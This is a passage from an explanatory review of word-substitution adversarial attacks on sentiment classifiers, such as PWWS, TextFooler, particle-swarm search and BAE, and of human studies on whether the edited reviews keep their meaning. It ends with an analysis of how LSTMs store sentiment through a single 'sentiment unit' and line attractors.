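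On Yelp, this attack cut the accuracy of an LSTM from 95.3% to 24.0%. When the program chose among the permitted substitutions at random, accuracy fell only to 94.5%. The LSTM labelled one lukewarm review of a Vietnamese restaurant negative with 97% confidence. The program then changed "this" to "that", "place" to "location", "sprouts" to "sprout" and the name "jenni" to "jenny". These changes cut the probability of "negative" to 0%, although none of the four words expresses an opinion.

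The language-model limit may explain why this attack failed on more reviews than the genetic one. The limit applies to the whole text, so each unlikely word leaves less room for others. Alzantot and colleagues' filter only ranks the candidates for one position and keeps the best four, however improbable they are.

Checking every possible substitution at every step is also slow. A 150-word review has up to 2,250 of them. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, save queries by ranking the words once at the start. Their attack, PWWS, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. For each word it finds the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability most, and it records the size of that drop, $\Delta P_i^*$. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, which is the drop when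 UNK replaces the word. The two numbers give a priority score:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \, \Delta P_i^*$$

The program then makes the substitutions in descending order of $H_i$ until the label changes.

Suppose that in a positive review, hiding "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.30, while replacing it with its most damaging synonym lowers that probability by 0.05. For "film", the two drops are 0.02 and 0.12. If we leave out the denominator, which is the same for both words, "superb" scores $e^{0.30} \times 0.05 = 0.067$ and "film" scores $e^{0.02} \times 0.12 = 0.122$. The program therefore replaces "film" first, even though hiding "superb" lowers the probability much more.

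The formula gives saliency a fairly small role. Saliencies in the same review can differ by at most 1, so one word's saliency factor can be at most $e$ (about 2.7) times another's. The drops from synonyms can differ by a much larger ratio.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler searches against a BiLSTM on IMDB. All of them used WordNet synonyms.

| Search | Accuracy after the attack | Words replaced |
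|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.9% | |
| Random synonyms | 37.8% | 17.8% |
| Synonyms chosen by gradient | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Most damaging synonyms, in text order | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Most damaging synonyms, in order of saliency | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| PWWS | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Most of the attack's success came from choosing, for each word, the synonym that most lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Making these substitutions in order from the start of the review worked almost as well as PWWS and changed only slightly more words.

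Random synonyms did far more harm here than in the Yelp experiment. The reviews and networks differed, but the lists of substitutes probably mattered too. Kuleshov and colleagues' random search could use only words that passed the language-model check. Ren and colleagues' version had no such check, and in one of their examples it replaced "story" with "taradiddle" and "love" with "honey".

WordNet also groups words by sense without regard to tone. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the classifier's output for one review from 96.7% positive to 74.8% negative, though many readers might also call the edited review negative. For names, places and numbers, PWWS adds a substitute of the same type that is frequent in reviews with the opposite label. It flipped a convolutional network's label for one negative review by changing only the reviewer's score, from "1/10" to "7".

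### Fewer queries and stricter filters

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set stricter limits on substitutes. Their attack, TextFooler, ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's score. It then takes up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours for each word in turn. A candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word, and a separate network must rate the edited text as close enough in meaning to the original. If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler uses the one that best preserves the meaning. If none does, it uses the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the original label and moves on to the next word.

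Against a BiLSTM, the results were as follows:

| Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| Yelp | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |

Jin and colleagues compare the 5.1% of words their attack changed in IMDB reviews with the 14.7% changed by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. Much of that difference comes from review length. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words, so 14.7% is at most about 15 words. Jin and colleagues' reviews average 215 words, so 5.1% is about 11 words.

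Jin and colleagues also tested the contribution of the word ranking by having the program pick words at random, while keeping the method of choosing substitutes and the share of words changed. On the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% with random picks and 11.5% with the ranking. The order matters much more when the attacker can change only a fixed number of words in a short text. The text-order search of Ren and colleagues performed well, but it could continue until the label changed, and IMDB reviews offered it plenty of words.

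### Particle swarms and longer lists of substitutes

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the list of substitutes and the search. The substitutes come from HowNet, a database that defines more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

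This rule produces much longer lists, averaging 13.9 substitutes per word on IMDB, compared with 3.6 from WordNet and 3.4 from the method of Alzantot and colleagues. If each word can also stay unchanged, ten words have about 10 million possible combinations with 4 substitutes each and about 577 billion with 14. The longer lists also include words that aren't synonyms. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet's 63 substitutes include "cake", "ham" and "popcorn". Replacing "pie" with "ham" changes what a reviewer ate, though it may not change whether the reviewer liked it.

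The search method is particle swarm optimization, or PSO. It begins with 60 versions of the review, each with one random substitution. The program records the most damaging text each version has reached so far, and the most damaging text reached by any version. In each round, a version can move towards its own best text and the shared best text by copying words from them. Over the run, the chance of moving towards its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of moving towards the shared best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The versions therefore explore separately at first and later gather around the shared best text.

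After each round, the program may also make a random substitution. If $m$ is the share of words already changed, the probability is

$$P = \max(0,\ 1 - 2m)$$

The chance that the search makes another random substitution falls from 80% when 10% of a review's words have been changed to zero when half have been. This limits unnecessary edits.

Zang and colleagues ran their attack and two older ones on the same BiLSTM, which had 89.1% accuracy on IMDB and 83.8% on the Treebank. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words from each collection, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 25% of the words.

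| Attack | IMDB: success | IMDB: words changed | Treebank: success | Treebank: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 86.9% | 9.8% | 67.7% | 12.0% |
| PWWS | 87.2% | 6.5% | 73.3% | 10.3% |
| PSO with sememes | 100.0% | 3.7% | 93.8% | 9.1% |

They also tested other combinations of list and search, which helps separate the two effects. With WordNet synonyms, switching from the greedy search of PWWS to PSO raised the success rate by 11.5 percentage points on IMDB and 5.9 on the Treebank. With the greedy search, switching from WordNet to sememes raised it by 8.0 points on IMDB and 14.4 on the Treebank. The Treebank's short sentences offer few positions to change, so more options at each position help more than a better search. Two other rows, counter-fitted neighbours with PSO and sememes with the genetic search, are identical in all six figures, which suggests a copying error.

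Loosening the genetic attack's rules had a similar effect to using a longer list. Its success rate rose to 96.9% on IMDB and 90.3% on the Treebank, but human readers then disagreed with the original label more often. Success rates therefore depend on the allowed edits as well as the classifier, so comparing two attacks that allow different edits does not show which search is better.

### When two swaps do more together

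A greedy search works well if each substitution has about the same effect regardless of the others. This may not hold in an LSTM, because a word's effect depends on the words before it. Suppose the wrong label has a probability of 0.20. Swap A alone lowers it to 0.18 and swap B alone lowers it to 0.19, but both together raise it to 0.60. A greedy search that accepts only improvements will never make either swap. A genetic search can have A in one parent and B in another, and crossover can then combine them.

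In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed that choosing the best set of substitutions is a case of a problem that is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. Greedy searches have performance guarantees if substitutions show diminishing returns, meaning that a swap never adds more after other swaps than it would alone. Liu and colleagues found a counterexample to diminishing returns in a BERT classifier trained on IMDB. Swapping in "get" raised the probability of "negative" by only 2.9 millionths on its own and 4.8 millionths after the program had swapped in "cinema".

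Their own search starts from the original review and makes the best available change at each step. It can add a substitution, undo one, or exchange one for another, and it stops when no single change helps. Undoing earlier choices lets it recover from some mistakes that trap a greedy search. Across 26 models, it usually needed about a tenth as many queries as population searches and succeeded at least as often.

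If returns do diminish, and at least one word has more than two substitutes, this search is guaranteed to reach at least half of the highest possible probability of the wrong label. That may not be enough to change the label. If the highest possible probability is 0.90, for example, the search is guaranteed to reach only 0.45, and at 0.45 the classifier would still choose the correct label.

### Substitutes that fit the sentence

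A fixed list of synonyms ignores context, so it might give "broke" as a substitute for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gets its substitutes from BERT, which was originally trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it. The attack hides a word in the review and takes the 50 words that BERT predicts are most likely in its place.

A word that fits the sentence can still reverse its meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore removes antonyms and requires a high similarity score between the edited and original texts. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It can also insert a new word beside an existing one, which the rule of Jia and colleagues does not cover. In one example, a BERT classifier's label changed from positive to negative when the sentence was edited to read "This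 lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", even though "lovely" and "pleasant" are words of praise.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also attacked a BiLSTM. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 85 | 82 |
| TextFooler | 31 | 28 | 20 |
| BAE, replacing words | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| BAE, inserting words | 17 | 22 | 23 |
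| BAE, replacing or inserting at each position | 16 | 19 | 8 |
| BAE, replacing and inserting at each position | 4 | 9 | 5 |

These figures come from datasets much smaller than the ones that usually go by the same names. Each has 900 training sentences and 100 test sentences, and the Amazon sentences average about 10 words. One percentage point is a single test sentence, so the difference between 16% and 17% is too small to be meaningful. The fall from 88% to 4% is far too large to be chance, but the classifier had very little training data, and the strongest version of the attack adds words as well as replacing them.

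TextFooler was also much weaker here than in the original tests. On the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, it left Garg and Ramakrishnan's BiLSTM with 25.5% accuracy, while Jin and colleagues had measured 3.1% on a similar network. One likely reason is that Garg and Ramakrishnan gave their BiLSTM counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms close together. TextFooler chooses its substitutes from the same kind of vectors, so each swap changes the input only slightly. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, used ordinary GloVe vectors. Differences in the similarity filter could also have contributed.

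In another experiment on Amazon product reviews, Zhu and Woo (2018), in *Adversarial Product Review Generation with Word Replacements*, used a simple rule-based procedure to replace words in positive and negative reviews with synonyms. Their classifier combined a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, with a BiLSTM. Its performance dropped on the edited reviews, a result they describe as preliminary. The evidence on synonym attacks for product reviews is consistent with the evidence for film reviews but much more limited.

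### An undefended BiLSTM in 2026

Bouri and colleagues give the most recent figures for an undefended BiLSTM, which has 89.1% accuracy on the full IMDB test set. They used OpenAttack, a public software package, to run three of the attacks on 1,000 reviews that the BiLSTM had classified correctly.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | 0.2% |
| Genetic | Counter-fitted vectors | 1.6% |
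| PSO | HowNet sememes | 0.3% |

The network kept the correct label on 2, 16 and 3 reviews respectively. Bouri and Saoud reported the same clean accuracy and the same range under attack in 2025, so their paper may repeat the earlier measurements.

Bouri and colleagues regard PSO as a stronger attack than PWWS because it can find combinations of swaps that work together. PSO had no advantage over PWWS against this undefended network, but PSO with sememes beat PWWS by 13 percentage points on IMDB in tests by Zang and colleagues. Review length probably explains much of the difference. Zang and colleagues used texts of at most 100 words, while this BiLSTM reads up to 512. A longer review gives a greedy search more places to find a damaging synonym, so the attack depends less on finding the right combination.

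The 1.6% for the genetic attack is also lower than the 6.9% that Jia and colleagues measured in 2019, even though their figure counts mistakes the network made before any edits as errors. The difference is probably due to their stricter rules for substitutes or to differences between the networks.

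## Whether the edited reviews still mean the same

The attack programs compare a classifier's answer on an edited review with the label of the original review, assuming that synonyms leave that label unchanged. If a substitution turns a complaint into praise, a classifier that correctly changes its answer is marked wrong, and the published accuracy is too low. An undefended BiLSTM that gets only 0.2% of edited reviews right may therefore have learned more than it seems to have.

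Published examples partly support this objection. Zang and colleagues show how three attacks edited an IMDB review that calls a film Oliver Stone's "best". The genetic attack replaced "best" with "higher", PWWS with "respectable", and the particle swarm search with "bestest". In a review that calls a film one of the "worst" of its genre, the same attacks replaced "worst" with "biggest", "tough" and "seediest", respectively. "Bestest" is odd but still praise, "higher" makes no sense in the sentence, and "biggest" removes the criticism.

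In an example from Liu and colleagues, an attack using WordNet synonyms changed "This movie is bad!" to "This movie is tough!" and replaced "poor" with "short" in the description of the acting. Although "tough" could describe a demanding film, a reader can have little doubt that the edited review is negative, because the writer still calls the film stupid and would still rather be beaten than watch it again.

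### The same label and the same meaning

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 IMDB reviews edited by their genetic attack, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original labels. The volunteers then compared edited reviews with the originals and rated each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The mean rating was 2.23, which is much closer to the middle of the scale than to "very similar", though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small. They don't report how often the volunteers agreed with the labels of unedited reviews, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches were due to the edits.

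A review's meaning can change considerably without changing its label, because the label records only whether the overall opinion is positive or negative. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. An IMDB reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" ever, and TextFooler changed the word to "neatest". This reversed the sentence's meaning, but people who read the whole edited review still gave it the lowest sentiment rating, 1 out of 5.

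A classifier makes a mistake if it labels a negative review positive, however strange the review's wording. The stronger claim, that the classifier's answer depends on differences that don't affect meaning, also requires the edit to preserve the review's meaning. Swapping "dullest" for "neatest" removes evidence of dislike, so a less negative score would be reasonable, though a positive label would not.

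The two tests gave different results in a larger study. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, including versions that nine word-swap attacks had edited to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants chose the original label for 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the unedited ones. Their mean rating for whether an edit preserved the meaning was 2.11, on a scale of no (1), somehow (2), almost (3) and yes (4).

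The table gives the results for six of the attacks.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Original label kept | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Genetic, faster version | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
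| PSO | HowNet sememes | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% |
| None | | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

PWWS and the search by Kuleshov and colleagues have the same score for preserving meaning, but they differ by 12 percentage points in how often participants' labels matched the original ones. The three attacks that use counter-fitted vectors, which keep antonyms apart, did not significantly lower this agreement. BAE's edits look fairly natural, but participants' labels matched the original ones only slightly more often than coin flips would.

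Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of editing, with up to 40% of the words changed, so heavily edited texts may be more common in the sample than in the attacks' usual output. More editing made the texts less clear and more suspicious but had no measurable effect on the label. The low scores for meaning may therefore somewhat understate how well the attacks usually preserve it.

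### Stricter rules for substitutes

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separate four constraints that an edit may have to satisfy. They illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- **Meaning:** "a winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammar:** "Shall I compares thee" breaks this one.
- **Overlap:** the edited text must share most of its characters with the original, which rules out heavy misspelling.
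- **Non-suspicion:** "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line.

Synonym attacks are supposed to meet all four requirements. To test this, Morris and colleagues collected successful edits from the genetic attack against an LSTM and from TextFooler against BERT, 100 for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten paid workers per edit rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

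They asked about meaning because people tend to call two texts "similar" if most of the words match, even when the meanings differ. By that reasoning, Alzantot and colleagues set a lenient test by asking about similarity. The judgements are also rather noisy, since on average about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five answers.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some of these mistakes are rare in human writing. Errors like "I can't compares" appeared 25 times in the original texts and 328 times in the edited ones. In another test, workers judged whether Rotten Tomatoes sentences were real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 57% of TextFooler's edited sentences and wrongly marked 19% of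 the originals as altered.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. The original attack accepts a substitute if its word vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to that of the original word, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The strict version requires at least 0.9, as well as a similarity of at least 0.98 between vectors for the whole texts. Morris and colleagues set both thresholds from workers' judgements of meaning. The strict version also rejects any edit in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

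The next table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. The last three rows give the success rate with one of the strict version's rules removed.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, strict version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, strict version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
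| Strict, without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Strict, without the text threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Strict, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

Of the three rules, the word threshold lowers the attack's success rate most. Without it, the attack succeeded as often on IMDB as the original TextFooler did, probably because changing one word hardly moves the vector of a long review. The grammar checker blocks very few attacks that pass the other two rules, so poor grammar doesn't explain why the original attack was so successful. A better search wouldn't have helped much under the strict rules, since the genetic search reached a success rate of only 12.0% on Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

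The drop in success overstates how many of the original failures were invalid, because the strict rules also block reasonable substitutions. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen examples. In one, the rules stopped TextFooler from changing a "powerful" story into a "pompous" one, which reverses the judgement. In another, the rules stopped it from replacing "passable" with "presentable" in "a passable date film". Many readers would accept that swap, which had changed BERT's prediction from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive.

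### Substitutions written by people

If the programs just choose synonyms badly, people might do better. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 paid workers to edit 170 IMDB reviews by changing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar. The edits targeted RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that was 93.8% accurate on the IMDB test set. A web page highlighted the words that most influenced the model's prediction and showed the new prediction after every change. Each worker had to try at least 15 rounds of changes per review.

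Separate groups of readers then rated the results for sentiment and naturalness, with about 3.5 ratings per text. Mozes and colleagues counted a label as kept if the mean sentiment rating fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint as the original label. They left out 80 texts whose mean rating was exactly at the midpoint. The "Both" column is the product of the two columns before it, so it is approximate.

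| Source of edits | Changed the classifier's label | Readers kept the original label | Both | Added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% |
| Genetic, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% |
| BAE, replacing words | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% |

The workers did worse than every program at keeping the sentiment. Readers kept the original label for 58% of the workers' edits that changed RoBERTa's label, compared with 90% of those that didn't. Many of the successful edits therefore seem to have worked by changing the opinion itself. The workers also used far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 for each successful, sentiment-preserving edit, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO. Their poor results show that such edits are hard to find by hand, but don't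 show that they are rare.

Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, those written by people were not significantly more or less natural than those written by the programs.

BAE and PSO both kept the label far more often here than in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Review length is a likely reason. The survey used texts of at most 50 words, while a full IMDB review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a reader can still tell the overall opinion even if an edit reverses the sentiment of one sentence.

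### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so some researchers now use language models to judge the edits. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two such judges to filter edits to short Amazon reviews. Klein used the edited reviews to test simple classifiers that predict sentiment from a language model's hidden states. Some edits added or removed a negation or a reference to the writer, while a control set only replaced neutral words with synonyms.

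The judges, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b, each found the sentiment unchanged in 98% or 99% of the synonym swaps, but Qwen accepted about 72% of the swaps and gpt-oss about 88%. They seem to have rejected most of the others because the wording was less fluent. Klein measures the judges' agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.37 to 0.39 for these swaps and 0.18 for edits that changed a negation. On restaurant reviews, where an older Qwen model was the first judge, it was 0.07 for synonym swaps.

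On 529 pairs of restaurant reviews with human labels, gpt-oss agreed with the majority of human workers 92% of the time, about as often as a single worker did, while the older Qwen model agreed on 77% to 84% of the pairs. Of the edits that both models accepted, 94% were correct by the human labels, but requiring both models to accept an edit also removed half of the correct ones.

The judges were less reliable at detecting changes in the strength of an opinion, which synonyms often cause. Klein inserted phrases into Amazon reviews to make the opinion clearly stronger or weaker. gpt-oss accepted 58% to 68% of these edits as preserving the meaning, and Qwen accepted 18%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then checked 100 Amazon edits that both judges had accepted. The two models agreed on 73% of them (kappa 0.45) and rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong.

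*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool for altering prompts and reports results from a single judge, Llama-3.3-70B. The model classified 74% of word-level edits as having the same meaning as the original, compared with 15% of edits designed to change the content. The word-level figure combines synonyms with typos and dropped words, and the texts were general prompts, so it is only loosely comparable with the results for reviews.

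### How much of the brittleness survives

For LSTMs, the most useful figures come from Zang and colleagues, who had workers label the sentiment of edited sentences that had fooled a BiLSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Three workers voted on each of 200 sentences per attack. For unedited sentences, they chose the original label 90.0% of the time. The last column is again the product of the two before it.

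| Attack | Attack success | Readers kept the original label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| Genetic, looser rules | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |
| PWWS | 73.3% | 72.0% | 53% |
| PSO | 93.8% | 70.5% | 66% |

By the usual count, PSO reduces the BiLSTM's accuracy from 83.8% to about 5%. Accuracy is about 28% if we count only the errors that readers confirmed. The 28% figure is probably too high, because readers also disagreed with one in ten of the original labels. An attack also stops at its first success, so a review with an invalid edit may have a valid one that it never tried.

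The correction is smaller for longer reviews. If we apply the volunteers' 92.3% agreement to the genetic attack's 97% success rate on IMDB, about 90% of the attacked reviews are confirmed failures. The LSTM's accuracy would then be about 9% instead of 3%. The label test confirms roughly two thirds to three quarters of the reported failures on Treebank sentences and about nine tenths of those on IMDB.

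Far fewer attacks succeed when every edit must also pass strict automatic checks of meaning and grammar. In tests by Morris and colleagues, only 6% to 16% of TextFooler's successes against BERT remained, but they did not run the strict attack on an LSTM. The closest LSTM result is the 6.9% accuracy that Jia and colleagues measured under their faster genetic attack. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave that attack the best score for preserving meaning, but the score was 2.67 out of 4, which is short of "almost" the same. The LSTM's errors on these reviews are therefore well established, but the share caused by edits that truly preserve meaning is unknown.

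Failures are hardest to dispute when the edited words carry little or no opinion. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". In an example from Zang and colleagues, a classifier changed its label for a Treebank sentence from negative to positive when a film's "utter lack of tension" became an "utter dearth of tension". The Yelp review that Kuleshov and colleagues edited is another example. Typos inside a word are about as unlikely to change the meaning, since readers saw the same sentiment in nearly all the misspelled reviews that Pruthi and colleagues checked.

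## How a recurrent network stores the sentiment of a review

An LSTM reads a review one word at a time, so its internal state has to keep evidence of sentiment from the opening words until the end. Radford and colleagues found much of this evidence in a single number in the internal state of a network they had not trained to classify anything.

### The sentiment unit

The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which each input has more influence on how the state changes. Its state had 4,096 entries, called units. It was trained only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes in total, and received no sentiment labels. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

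Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the finished network and recorded all 4,096 values of the cell state after the last byte. They trained a logistic regression on these values. Like the last step of an LSTM classifier, it turns a weighted sum of the values into a probability. It reached 91.8% accuracy on the two-way Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the best earlier result was 90.2%. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough to beat that earlier result.

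A classifier can learn from so few examples if only a few of its inputs matter. When the researchers inspected the weights, one unit stood out. Its values at the end of IMDB reviews fell into two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Within a review, the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage the network was reading.

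It is unclear why a single unit came to follow sentiment so closely. Radford and colleagues suggest that knowing the sentiment of a review helps predict its text, since a reviewer who has complained will probably go on complaining. They also suspect that the gates contribute. An LSTM's gates multiply the state entry by entry, which may make training more likely to store a concept in one entry instead of spreading it over many.

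The unit also affects what the network writes. Radford and colleagues had the network generate reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. At +1, the output included "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it included "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, such as "Great little item." The researchers think this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

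On Yelp, the method soon stopped improving. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews and rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled reviews grew ten-thousandfold. With all the training data it reached 95.22%. A classifier based on weighted word counts scored 93.66%, and one that counted phrases of up to five words scored 95.64%. Radford and colleagues offer three explanations:

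- Product reviews seldom discuss hospitality or atmosphere, which matter in reviews of restaurants.
- A network that reads bytes seems to concentrate on the last few sentences of a long text.
- A simple classifier can learn only so much from a fixed set of features, however many examples it gets.

### Removing the unit

Because the one unit did almost as well as all 4,096, Radford and colleagues concluded that it held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by deleting the unit. They trained new logistic regressions on different sets of units from the published network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

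| Units available to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the other units must hold nearly all of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. This shows that sentiment is not stored only in that unit, though the unit may still be unusually informative, since each classifier had the advantage of using 100 units instead of one.

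The researchers trained a new classifier after each deletion, and the new classifier could learn to use other units. The deletion test therefore measures what information remains rather than how much an existing classifier relies on the deleted unit. Even so, studying one unit at a time could easily miss how the network works, and the next group of researchers analyzed the whole state instead.

### Finding the line attractor

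Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied networks trained directly on binary sentiment labels, with an LSTM for Yelp reviews as their main example. They recorded the LSTM's hidden states while it read 1,000 test reviews and found that two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. In an untrained LSTM that read the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more directions.

They then treated the network as a dynamical system, meaning a rule that turns each state into the next one:

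$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, v_t)$$

Here $F$ combines all the LSTM's update equations, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $v_t$ is the current word vector. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that $F$ leaves unchanged when the input is zero, so $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. A zero input is a fair substitute for a neutral word because the average word vector in this network was very close to zero.

Solving the fixed-point equation directly is impractical for a large network, so a program searches for solutions. It starts from a state that the network visited while reading a real review, and it adjusts that state to make the following quantity as small as possible:

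$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

Here $q$ is the average squared change per unit in one step, and $N$ is the number of units. Maheswaranathan and colleagues counted a state as an approximate fixed point if $q$ was below $10^{-8}$, so a typical unit changed by less than 0.0001. They repeated the search from many starting states and found about 500 such points.

The points lay along a single, nearly straight curve. The curve ran in almost the same direction as the readout weights $w$, which convert the hidden state into the logit, so moving along it makes the classifier's prediction more positive or more negative, depending on the direction. When the researchers placed the network in a randomly chosen state from the test reviews and gave it no input, it settled near a fixed point within a few steps.

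This arrangement is a line attractor. The state returns quickly when pushed off the line, but it barely moves along the line by itself. A network can use such a line to store a running total, with each position standing for a different value.

A stored total would never drift on an exact line attractor, but real networks only approximate one. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) argues that training with random variation cannot reach an exact solution but can get close. The approximate solutions all drift slowly. A sentiment classifier can tolerate this drift because it needs to keep its total only until the end of the review.

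### How long the state keeps information

To measure the drift, Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised the network, which means that they replaced the complicated rule $F$ near each fixed point with the best straight-line approximation:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} v_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the state's displacement from the fixed point. The matrix $J^{\text{rec}}$ gives the effect of a small change in the old state on the new state, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ gives the effect of the word vector. In this approximation, each word affects the final state separately, and these effects add up. A word with vector $v$ and $k$ more words after it contributes $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} v$.

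Multiplying by the same matrix again and again is hard to picture, but in certain directions it is simple. Along these directions, the eigenvectors of the matrix, each step just multiplies a displacement by a fixed number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ words, a share $|\lambda|^k$ of the displacement is left. An eigenvalue of size 0.5 therefore halves the displacement at every word, while one very close to 1 preserves it. The time constant expresses the same information in words:

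$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

After $\tau$ words, about 37% of the displacement is left. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Most directions decayed much faster. The table shows how much of a word's effect would remain. Its time constant of 5 is an invented example of a fast direction.

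| Time constant | Size of eigenvalue | Left after 10 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 99% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 90% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.819 | 14% | almost nothing |

Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so only the slowest-decaying direction of the hidden state can retain most of the evidence from the first sentence to the last. That direction ran along the line of fixed points.

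### How far one word moves the state

Most of a word's immediate effect on the state disappears quickly. The part that lasts is the *input projection*, which is the amount by which one word moves the state along the line:

$$p = \ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} v$$

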